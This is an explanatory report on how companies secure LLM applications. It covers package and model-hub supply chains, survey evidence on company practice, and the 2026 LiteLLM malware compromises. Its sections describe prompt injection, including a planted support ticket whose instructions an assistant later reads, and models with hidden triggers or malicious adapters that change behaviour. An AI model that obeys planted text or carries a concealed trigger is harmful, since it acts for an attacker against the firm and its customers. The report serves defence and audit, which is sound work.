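# How companies secure LLM applications: packages, models from public hubs, and architecture

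## The parts of an LLM application and where attackers can enter

An LLM application, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives. The application includes the model and the code, data and accounts around it, and a company usually writes only part of this. The company installs packages, which are reusable code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). It may download a model that strangers trained, and it rents other services. Everything in the application that someone else made is its supply chain. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, divides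 that supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A flaw or malware in any of these can end up inside a company even if its own code is sound.

A hypothetical firm that sells kitchen appliances online has built a customer-support assistant from common components. The assistant uses an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does). The firm found the model on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. Model hubs are public sites where anyone can publish and download pretrained models. The firm runs the model on its own machine, lets the assistant search company documents, and has given it an account that can edit support tickets.

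### One customer message

A customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for a replacement. The application code receives the message and searches an index of the company's returns policy, product manuals and old tickets for relevant passages. It then combines the company's standing instructions, those passages and the customer's message into one long text.

That text goes to a gateway, a component that routes an application's requests to model providers and often holds their keys. One widely used gateway is LiteLLM, which Real Python's *LiteLLM* describes as an open-source gateway from BerriAI that puts more than 100 models behind a single interface. Switching from a hosted model to a local one requires changing one string in the code. A company can use LiteLLM as a library inside its own program or run it as a separate server, as the appliance firm does. According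 to LiteLLM, each application then gets a "virtual key" with a budget and a rate limit, while the real provider keys stay on the server, which also records each request and its cost. This is convenient for accounting, but it also means that one program, which the firm did not write, handles every customer conversation and holds every model key.

The gateway forwards the text to the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. The server runs the weights and returns text that includes a reply to the customer and may also include a structured request to change ticket 4471 to "send replacement". The model can't edit tickets, so the application code reads the request and makes the change, using an account the firm set up. An attacker who manipulates the model can therefore do as much damage as that code and account permit.

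| Part | Who made it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | The firm | Customer messages, the document index, the ticket account |
| Document index | An outside software project; the documents come from the firm, its suppliers and its customers | Whatever staff have loaded into it |
| Gateway | An outside open-source project | Every prompt and answer, and the model keys |
| Inference server | An outside open-source project | The model files, the graphics processors, the network around its machine |
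| Model | A publisher on the hub, often working from another publisher's model | Only the text it receives, provided its files contain no code |
| Ticket system | An outside company | Customer records and order history |

### One build

The customer's message passes only through software that someone installed earlier, during a build on a developer's laptop or an automated build machine.

Building an LLM application starts with packages. A developer lists a dozen or so, and the installer fetches them, then the packages those need, and so on. A package installed only because another needs it is called a transitive dependency. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the packages behind 3,859 public applications on Hugging Face. The developers had named 6,089 package versions directly, and these brought in another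 2,773. Nearly half of the dependency chains were seven layers deep, and the longest had fifteen. The study covered public projects rather than company deployments, but depth depends mostly on the packages, so a company that installs the same ones gets the same layers.

Next the build downloads a model repository, which is one model's folder on the hub. It holds the weights, configuration files, usually a chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the model's input text) and sometimes other code. The inference server then loads these files into memory.

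Models are also often built from other models. Ma and colleagues found that 42.8% of the models the applications used directly were fine-tuned, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further. One chain of derived models was 40 generations long. Tracing all the chains produced 109,211 models, about 90% of which derived from 161 originals. So a repository with a famous model's name in its title may well come from someone unknown to that model's maker, and the appliance firm has to find out who published it.

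The machine that builds an assistant often has more access than the finished assistant does. It commonly holds credentials for the firm's source code and cloud accounts. A package that runs code during installation can read whatever that machine can read, without any input from a customer.

### Four kinds of attack

The two walks pass different things an attacker might control, and they pass them at different times.

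To deliver a **malicious package**, an attacker must control what the registry delivers under a name that the firm installs. The attacker can hijack a real project's release process, or publish a package under a lookalike name and wait for someone to mistype the real one. The attack takes effect when the package installs or when a program first loads it.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attack probably originated in Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its automated build. According to *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security company Integrity360, the second version contained a `.pth` file. Python reads such files every time it starts, so the malicious code could run in any Python program on the same installation, including programs that never used LiteLLM. Because of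 a bug, the file kept launching new processes until a machine at FutureSearch crashed, and researchers there then found the malware. The two accounts disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while Integrity360's timeline has PyPI quarantining the project at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. Either period is long enough for an automated build to download the newest version. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect customers running its official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with its dependencies pinned (fixed to exact versions).

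A legitimate package with a security flaw differs from a malicious package because the attacker controls nothing in the registry and must find a way to send harmful input to the flawed code. Companies look for both kinds of package in the same audit, which is probably why people call both "supply chain" risks.

An attacker can create a **malicious model repository** by publishing a model, or by taking over the account of someone who does, and the firm may then choose to download it. If the files contain code that runs when a program opens them, the attack takes effect when the inference server loads the model. NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms and the platforms' checks did not flag them.

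A model can also cause harm through its behaviour, with nothing happening when it loads. It might answer normally for months and misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a malicious adapter, a small add-on file of extra weights, can change a model's behaviour while leaving the base weights unchanged. A firm that verified only the base weights would miss the change.

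**A weakness in the architecture** lets in an attacker who has no influence over anything the firm installed. The attacker needs only a network path to a service that should have been private, or a key that someone left readable. The weakness is usable from deployment until someone fixes it.

Attackers can get in through ordinary configuration mistakes. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes inference servers that run without authentication, so anyone who finds one can use its expensive processors, copy the model or tamper with it. A web server that serves a configuration file by mistake can reveal a company's provider keys. In a developer discussion collected in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), one poster warned that users of ComfyUI, an image-generation tool, had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet by copying a single command-line option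 without understanding it.

Some architectural weaknesses do no harm by themselves. Suppose the appliance firm's assistant uses an account that can edit every customer's tickets, although it only needs access to the ticket of the customer it is talking to. The connection between the model's output and the ticket system is a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parts that should not fully trust each other, and the firm has placed almost no restrictions there.

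**Prompt injection** is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker only needs to control some text that the model will read. In the direct form, a customer types the instructions into the chat. In the indirect form, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define it, the instructions sit in outside content, such as a document or an email, that the application later gives to the model. For example, an attacker could open a support ticket in March that contains instructions for the assistant, and the attack would take effect in June, when the document search retrieves that ticket while the assistant is helping someone else.

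Prompt injection works because the firm's instructions, the retrieved passages and the customer's message all reach the model as one text, and the model can't reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. It heads the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes relatively few recorded cases. The top ranking doesn't necessarily mean a company should fix it first.

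Real incidents often combine these. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted a random sample of 100 GitHub security advisories on LLM-related software by OWASP's 2025 categories. Supply chain applied to 44, excessive agency (a model with more permissions or autonomy than is safe) to 20 and prompt injection to 18. The supply chain figure may overstate how common the problem is, because the sample came from a database of flaws in published packages. In total, 37 advisories needed more than one label, and ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also involved excessive agency. In one, text from the attacker shaped a tool's arguments, and the system passed the model's output unchecked to an interface that executes commands. The underlying coding errors were old ones, such as command injection and unsafe deserialization (turning a stored file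 back into objects in memory in a way that can run code).

For the appliance firm, the planted ticket and the over-powerful account are therefore parts of the same problem. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, draws a similar conclusion in the announcement of the 2026 edition (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). He recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

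### If the firm uses a hosted model

The firm can instead give up its own server and call a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets its code send text to a provider's machines and get text back. It then loads no model files, so code in a malicious model repository can no longer run on its hardware, and it has no inference server to leave exposed. The provider takes over those risks, but the firm can't inspect the model and has to rely on what the provider tells it.

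Many of the other risks remain with a hosted model. The gateway still comes from PyPI, so the malicious LiteLLM releases would have reached the firm just as easily. A firm that wants only the library can reduce its exposure somewhat by using litellm-core, a smaller package with fewer mandatory dependencies that is described in LiteLLM's *Getting Started*. The hosted model reads the same old tickets, including the planted instructions, and the ticket account has the same powers. The key in the gateway now belongs to a paid account, so a thief could use it to run up charges. Customer conversations also now go to the provider. NCSC New Zealand warns that arrangements like this blur who is responsible for what, and suggests settling it in the contract, including whether the provider may train on the firm's data and whether the firm may audit the provider.

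Outsourcing the entire chatbot may not make a company any safer. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that embeds a supplier's chatbot as external JavaScript. The retailer does not need to run its own model or gateway, but the chatbot can access logged-in customers' details and conversation history, so anyone who compromises the supplier's script can access them too.

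### Security maturity

Two firms whose LLM applications have identical parts can differ greatly in security maturity, which is how consistently an organisation carries out security practices, as shown by evidence and not by policy alone.

One rule at the appliance firm is that the inference server loads only model versions that a named engineer has approved. The firm has a policy once someone writes this rule down. It follows the policy if the live server, the test server, and developers' laptops are all configured to use approved versions. It can show that the policy works if someone has tried to load an unapproved model, the attempt failed, and there is a record of the failure. Many audits check only the written policy, because documents are easy to collect.

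*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that could provide better evidence. Every incoming package or model must pass through the gate, which records which checks triggered, what they found or could not find, and whether the item was allowed, quarantined or blocked. The paper also describes plans to attack the gate with a compromised package in a controlled registry, malicious model files collected from Hugging Face, and models with hidden triggers. There are no results from these tests yet, but a company could build a similar gate at modest cost, and an auditor could ask to see its log.

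Following a recommended practice is not enough to keep attackers out. LiteLLM ran a security scanner in its build, which would satisfy most checklists, and its maintainers believe the attackers got in through that scanner. NCSC New Zealand acknowledges that the effectiveness of the newer AI security tools "can be hard to verify" and tells organisations to assess them before relying on them. For the appliance firm, that means testing its scanner with a file it should flag and checking which credentials the scanner can read while it runs.

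## What surveys and public code show about company practice

Most figures on how many companies secure their AI come from surveys, in which one person answers for the whole company. A "yes" usually means only that some policy or process exists, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. Public source code is more direct evidence because it shows what developers wrote, but much of it doesn't belong to companies.

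### UK businesses of every size

Of the surveys, the British *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) comes closest to describing ordinary companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it with the Home Office, and the research firm Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. The survey found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, for a total of 31%.

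Ipsos asked those 31% whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI, and 24% said yes. Another 38% of this group had none but might introduce some within a year, and 31% had none and no plans to introduce any. DSIT's release describes the 38% as planning to act, but they said only that they "may", so they might not follow through.

That means about 7% of all UK businesses have at least an active interest in AI and also report a practice for securing it. The 24% somewhat understates the share among companies that already use AI, because it also counts firms that are only thinking about it and have nothing to secure yet. The share among adopters could be at most about 35%, if every firm that answered "yes" had already adopted AI. Based on the effective sample size in DSIT's technical report, the margin of sampling error is around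 four percentage points either way.

The term "AI tools" is also broad here. Interviewers could explain that it covered ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as well as tools a company develops itself, so the 24% includes both accountants who paste text into a chatbot and firms that build their own tools. One small business told Ipsos that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. The appliance firm has built the same kind of LLM application, but the survey has no separate figure for companies like it.

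DSIT's release doesn't split the 24% by company size. It does show that adoption rises with size, to 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones, and it gives a full breakdown for questions about suppliers:

| Employees | Have a formal cyber security policy | Formally review immediate suppliers' risks | Formally review the wider supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 31% | 12% | 5% |
| 10–49 | 52% | 22% | 10% |
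| 50–249 | 75% | 30% | 13% |
| 250 or more | 89% | 48% | 24% |
| All businesses | 36% | 15% | 6% |

Nearly nine in ten large businesses have a policy, about half review their direct suppliers, and a quarter review their suppliers' suppliers. The sample included only 155 large businesses, so these figures could be off by about eight percentage points. Many of an LLM application's packages are transitive dependencies, so much of its supply chain comes from suppliers' suppliers.

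Even so, the 15% is a poor estimate of how many companies audit their packages. Ipsos told respondents that "suppliers" meant anyone who provides goods or services, so a review of the payroll company counts. The volunteers behind a PyPI package don't sell the company anything, so a manager may not think of them as suppliers. The figure can also leave out companies that scan their packages automatically but wouldn't call that a supplier review.

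Only 22% of businesses consider security "to a large extent" when they buy software, although 69% of large businesses do. The most common answer, from 38%, was that security isn't a major concern because they buy from established companies and feel protected. A medium-sized business in wholesale or retail told interviewers that during the rollout of a new customer database, it pointed out that the product didn't support multi-factor authentication but adopted it anyway.

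The survey also shows that an audit can easily be limited to paperwork. In the previous year, 18% of businesses had carried out a cyber security vulnerability audit, and 77% of those had checked whether a security strategy exists. The other answers Ipsos offered were whether security is part of the company's governance and whether all board members take part in discussing it. No answer covered testing whether a server rejects an unapproved model.

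### Executives and security chiefs

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In its survey, 64% of organisations said they had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third had no process.

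The World Economic Forum collected these answers between 25 August and 1 October 2025 from 804 people in 92 countries whom it judged qualified to respond. They included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives, 123 other senior executives, and academics and people from civil society and the public sector. The Forum doesn't describe any random selection. It wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, according to Tech Hero's *The Trends Reshaping Cybersecurity*.

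The jump from 37% to 64% needs some caution because the World Economic Forum didn't survey the same organisations in both years. The earlier figure comes from its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had 321 qualified respondents, and the later one comes from a group two and a half times that size. A rise of 27 points is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is unknown.

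### Why 24% and 64% can both be right

The two surveys questioned very different companies. According to DSIT's technical report, 81% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders, have fewer than ten staff, and another 16% have 10 to 49. In the smallest firms, the person answering was usually the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% had someone in an IT role looking after security. A company that employs a chief information security officer has already decided to spend money on security. The surveys also define size differently. The Forum calls an employer "small" if it has 1,000 staff or fewer, while DSIT calls a business "large" if it has 250 or more.

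Company size could account for the whole gap between the Forum's 64% and DSIT's 24%. The Forum's figure is less than three times DSIT's, and when Ipsos asked businesses whether they review suppliers, large ones were four times as likely to say yes as the smallest. This doesn't prove that size is the explanation, but it means the two figures could both be accurate.

The wording also makes a yes to the Forum more likely than a yes to Ipsos. A company might email a security questionnaire to a chatbot supplier, read the reply and sign the contract. It has then assessed the tool before deployment, so it can answer yes to the Forum. Ipsos asked about practices that manage the risks of *using* AI, which suggests practices that continue after the contract is signed, so the same company might honestly answer no.

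Both figures are also self-reported, and DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that reflect well on them. This would inflate both figures, and probably the Forum's more, because a security chief asked about security processes is assessing their own work.

If the appliance firm has thirty employees, the British figures are the better guide to how its competitors behave. The Forum's respondents are a better comparison for a bank, and most of them have a process, so merely having one is not an achievement. Neither result shows whether a company pins its packages, knows who published its model or has restricted what its assistant's account can do.

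### Companies that have had a breach

The third survey includes only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, whether through an attack or an accident. IBM produces it each year with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and the 2026 edition covers 602 organisations. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), roughly one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. IBM sells products for controlling access to data and advertises them on the same page.

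The 92% shows very little unless we compare it with the rest of the sample. If hardly any company had access controls, hardly any company with an AI incident would have them either, whether or not the controls help. IBM provides most of the data needed for this comparison. Only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% lacked them. If the controls made no difference, about 60% of the companies with an AI incident should have lacked them too.

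Assuming that both percentages measure the same thing and that the 40% applies to all 602 organisations, the numbers work out roughly like this:

| | AI incident | No AI incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access controls | 110 | 250 | 360 |
| Access controls | 10 | 230 | 240 |

About 31% of the organisations without controls had an AI incident, compared with 4% of those with controls, which would be a very strong association.

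That assumption is shaky. IBM's article doesn't give the wording of either question, and the 92% concerns *proper* controls while the 40% concerns any controls. A company whose controls failed might well decide afterwards that they hadn't been proper. The incident would then help put the company in the 92%, and the comparison would overstate the effect of controls. Companies that use AI heavily also have more for attackers to target, and may have added AI faster than they added controls. Since every organisation in the sample had some kind of breach, the survey can't show what companies without one were doing.

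IBM's description of the causes may be more useful than the percentage. The AI incidents often began with compromised APIs connected to the application, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud services, and the rates were similar for open-source and vendor-supplied AI. This fits the advice to look at architecture early. IBM also reports that prompt injection was the second most expensive type of AI incident, at an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The most expensive was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at $6.07 million. These averages don't indicate how often each type happens, and with only about 120 AI incidents across all types, each may rest on few cases.

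### Flagged models in public code

A search of source code avoids the flattering answers that people can give in surveys. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub, the largest public site for source code, for the exact names of 16,977 models with a possible security problem. The names came from a database kept by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face, as it stood in January 2026. Most of the problems relevant here involve pickle, a Python storage format that can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file.

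Projects referred to 3,757 of the models (22.1%), a total of 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. People had also fine-tuned 136 of the models into 419 further models, and 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face's hosting service referred to at least one.

The study found 22.1% of the flagged models in the code but doesn't report how often unflagged models appear there, so the figure is hard to interpret. Developers might be avoiding flagged models to some extent or ignoring the flags entirely.

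### One sentiment classifier

The study's main example is a small model that judges whether text is positive or negative, which the researchers call distilbert-student for short. Hugging Face user lxyuan published it, and it has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code.

If the appliance firm wants angry messages to go to the top of the support queue, a developer might search for a sentiment model, see its download count and copy one line of code containing its name. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 such references in 449 repositories. The flag appears on the model's Hugging Face page, but nothing in the copied line would alert a colleague reviewing it.

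The firm might then fine-tune the model on its own tickets. At least 24 published models were derived from this one, with 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 use safetensors, a format that stores numbers and descriptions but no executable code. The others kept the older format. Hugging Face's scanners hadn't checked most of them, but gave warnings for several that they had checked. A company that downloads one of these derived models could inherit the problem without seeing the original model's name.

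The model might also reach a company inside someone else's product. Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office workflows, names the model in its Hugging Face plugin, and the project publishes ready-made container images from the same code. The researchers count this as the model reaching production software. But the file they cite is written in TypeScript, and pickle is a Python format, so that code can't load the pickle file. It probably sends text to Hugging Face's servers, which run the model. If so, a company that installs Activepieces depends on the model but doesn't run its files, so the risk is much smaller than the count suggests.

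The study also doesn't show that anyone has been attacked through distilbert-student. One sentence calls widely used models like this one "confirmed malicious artifacts", but the ethics appendix treats the flags as signs of risk rather than proof of malice, which is the safer reading. The study's references date the model's page to 2023 and Protect AI's report on it to 2024, so some developers probably chose the model before any warning existed, though they may still be at fault for never checking it again.

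### Looking for provenance checks

The researchers studied how developers handle flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests. They turned each file into a graph of its function calls and data flows, replaced the model's name with a marker, and ran an algorithm to find the structures most often connected to the marker. The algorithm produced 809 patterns, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four groups.

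In the simplest group, the code passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. In another, the code first stores the name in a variable, and in a third it passes the name through a function the developer wrote. In the last group, an "if" statement controls the loading, based on conditions such as whether a copy is already on the disk. None of the patterns included a provenance check, which verifies who made the file or whether it is the expected one.

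This result is easy to overstate. The algorithm keeps only the most frequent structures, up to 50 for each software framework, so it would miss a check that only a few careful projects perform. Before running it, the researchers also removed nearly all text values except the model's name. Hugging Face recommends pinning a model by writing a commit hash, a string that identifies one exact version, in the code that downloads it. Going by the paper's description, this step would have removed that string too, so the study can't show how many of these projects had pinned their models. A company might also check models elsewhere, for example by letting its servers download only from an internal store of approved files.

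In a second analysis, the researchers checked whether the code loads flagged models in a way that exposes it to the problem Protect AI had found. They identified 554 relevant places and concluded that 553 were exposed. In 272 of them, the code called a loading function that they say offers no protection against a dangerous pickle file. In another 261, the developer had left out a protective setting or switched it off.

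Leaving a safety setting out is not as bad as switching it off. PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for running models, has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, so the same line of code can be dangerous on an old installation and reasonably safe on a current one. The clearest figure, though smaller, is the 48 places where the developer had typed a setting that allows Python files from the model repository to run on the user's machine. Some developers may have copied it from the model's instructions without knowing what it does. The conference reviewers, whose comments appear with the paper, added that the rules for judging the code resemble the rules for flagging the models, and that the paper has no evidence that an attacker could exploit these uses.

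These findings come from public code, which probably includes a good deal of coursework and abandoned experiments. Hugging Face made the most referenced model on the list for automated testing. It has 976 references in 350 repositories and is mostly harmless there. However, the search missed private code and any model name that a program assembles while running, and the researchers think the true exposure is larger than they measured. A company can resolve this uncertainty for itself fairly easily by searching its own repositories for model names and looking up each model's scan results on the hub, which is the first half of what the researchers did.

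### What developers believe about "safe" settings

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a small survey that suggests why developers leave out checks. Participants were recruited through social media and direct contact, and were not told that the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. Most worked in machine learning, and nine were security specialists.

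The participants saw short scripts that load a shared model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one. Two scripts used Keras, a popular machine-learning library, and differed only in whether a setting called `safe_mode` was on. Of the 53 participants, 44 worried that the model could run arbitrary code when the setting was off, but only eight did when it was on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 with the setting on.

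A similar pair used PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts what a file may contain. The number of people worried about code execution fell from 28 to 13, and comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0. The change may be smaller because "weights only" sounds less reassuring than "safe mode". With `weights_only` on, the user also has to obtain the code that defines the model separately. That extra work may have limited the change too, and some participants may have seen the code as a risk of its own.

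With `weights_only` off, PyTorch places no restriction on what a pickle file can do, yet only 28 of the 53 experienced users named code execution as a concern. When the same danger came with a setting called `safe_mode=False`, only nine failed to name it. Users seem to have relied more on the setting's name than on what it does. The name isn't always accurate either, because the same researchers found ways to run code through Keras with safe mode on.

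Scanning by a hub had a similar effect. Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues call their results indicative but not representative, which is right for a small sample of volunteers. The participants also saw two scripts that differed in a single setting, which strongly hinted at what should change their answer. But the shift with `safe_mode` is too large to be chance. It also matters for the company surveys, because managers who fill in questionnaires often rely on what developers say. If the developers think that a setting or a hub's scanner has dealt with the problem, the managers will report in good faith that the company assesses its AI tools.

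Four of the nine security specialists in the sample still worried with safe mode on, compared with four of the other 44 participants. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to have someone from security read the code that loads a model, not only the developer who wrote it.

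## Auditing third-party packages

Every LLM application contains packages, whether the company runs its own model or rents one, so an audit can sensibly start there. Most of the work is older than LLMs. In order, a company should:

1. list every package, direct and transitive, in a software bill of materials;
2. remove the packages it doesn't need;
3. check the names, maintainers and known vulnerabilities of the rest;
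4. pin each one to an exact version with a hash;
5. wait some days before accepting a new release;
6. install only from an internal mirror;
7. keep secrets off the machines that build software.

The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is a good test of these steps because LiteLLM was a popular, legitimate project that a careful reviewer would probably have approved, and several people involved published detailed timelines.

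### How attackers reached LiteLLM

The attackers started with Trivy, the Aqua Security scanner used in LiteLLM's build. In late February they exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated builds on GitHub and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The replacement took a few days, and anyone holding a token that still worked could have used it to copy the new secrets, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026).

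On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy inside a GitHub build. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with enough control over the repository can move it. Companies that had used the same tag for months therefore got the attackers' code. About half of the altered script stole credentials and the rest ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

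LiteLLM's build installed the Trivy scanner without pinning it and ran a compromised copy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists two other causes: all steps of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read all of those credentials, although it needed none of them.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, bypassing the project's normal release process. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway's server module, so developers who used LiteLLM only as a library were not affected by that version. Version 1.82.8 added the `.pth` startup file, so installing it was enough to expose a developer.

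FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code took SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, database passwords, `.env` files, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted the data, sent it to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's, and then tried to install a backdoor. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, it also tried to read every secret in the cluster and to spread to every machine. On the appliance firm's gateway, the stolen data would have included the model keys.

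### How long the packages were available

Published estimates of how long users were exposed range from 40 minutes to more than five hours. The longest comes from LiteLLM, which counts anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC as possibly affected. Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files by then. PyPI had blocked downloads earlier.

The LiteLLM malware was available on PyPI for about two and a half hours, so LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes can't be right. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its *Incident Report* (2026) gives the total exposure as 2 hours 32 minutes, with the first report arriving 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the count starts at 10:39, the first report came at 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. This matches FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the log of the engineer who discovered the malware. At 11:58 the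 engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container, found the malicious file and emailed PyPI.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in that time, and estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations took whichever version was newest. The download count doesn't show how many companies were affected, because one build server can download the same package many times a day. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK of 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines, which CloudSEK says needs independent verification. That estimate includes more than three times as many pipelines as PyPI counted downloads. Caching could explain part of the difference, but CloudSEK probably included many pipelines that could have installed the malware and didn't.

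### The second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists isolated environments for scans and tests, signed Docker images, and Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the rebuilt process to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0.

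*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was added to a public repository. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and found a GitHub token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's repositories. The attacker then pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster.

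The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 package was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that both the credential stealer and the backdoor ran every time Python started. This time the official Docker images were malicious too. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all pointed to malicious images.

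Suppose the appliance firm had used one of these controls and no others:

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan during the build | No protection: the advisory came too late | Probably none, for the same reason |
| Versions and hashes recorded before the attack | Protected | Protected |
| Seven-day delay on new releases | Protected | Protected |
| Review of the source code on GitHub | No protection: the malware wasn't there | Probably none: the release came from another repository |
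| Check that LiteLLM's own pipeline made the release | Would have raised suspicion, if LiteLLM had offered such evidence then | No protection: the pipeline built and signed it |
| Official Docker image under a tag such as `latest` | Protected | No protection |
| No secrets on the machine | Malware runs but finds little | Malware runs but finds little |

A vulnerability scanner compares installed versions with a database of reported problems. OSV, a public database of this kind, published its entry for the March packages, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), at 16:15 UTC, three hours after the quarantine. A scanner relying on that entry would have passed every build during the attack. The scan becomes useful the next day, for finding the builds that installed the bad versions.

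The problem with source review is the number of packages. FutureSearch's engineer found a suspicious 34-kilobyte startup file in the downloaded package and saw that GitHub had no release with that version number. Anyone who opened the package could have noticed the same things, but the engineer's tool had just installed 77 packages, too many to read before starting an editor plugin. It is more realistic to have a program compare each package with its public repository. LiteLLM made that comparison for its older releases after the attack.

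### Listing packages and removing some

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of every component in a piece of software, with exact versions. Free tools can produce one from a finished container image, which is better than using the developers' own list because the image also contains whatever the installer added. Setting this up takes perhaps a day, after which each build can generate a new SBOM.

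Although an SBOM does not block malicious packages, a company without one may not know that an incident affects it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists DSPy, Agno, Guardrails and Camel-AI among the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. A developer who installed any of them could have received the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

SBOMs usually fail because they cover too little. FutureSearch's own code used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded newer versions, so an SBOM of that code would have shown no problem. The malware came in through a plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. The plugin fetched LiteLLM as a dependency six minutes after the attackers uploaded the malware. The attackers had compromised LiteLLM through a scanner in its build. An SBOM of the finished application would have missed both the plugin and the scanner, so an SBOM needs to include editor plugins and everything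 the build runs.

Once the company has the list, it can start removing packages. Each one it drops is one fewer project whose stolen credentials can hurt it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM also connects to those models, but it sends the web requests itself and never installs the package, so the attack didn't affect it, according to LiteLLM (2026).

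After removing a package, developers have to write and maintain code that does what it did. That is reasonable for a few web requests but a bad idea for encryption. Removed packages also tend to return as dependencies of other packages. The company can catch this by comparing each build's SBOM with the last one.

### Checking names, maintainers and known flaws

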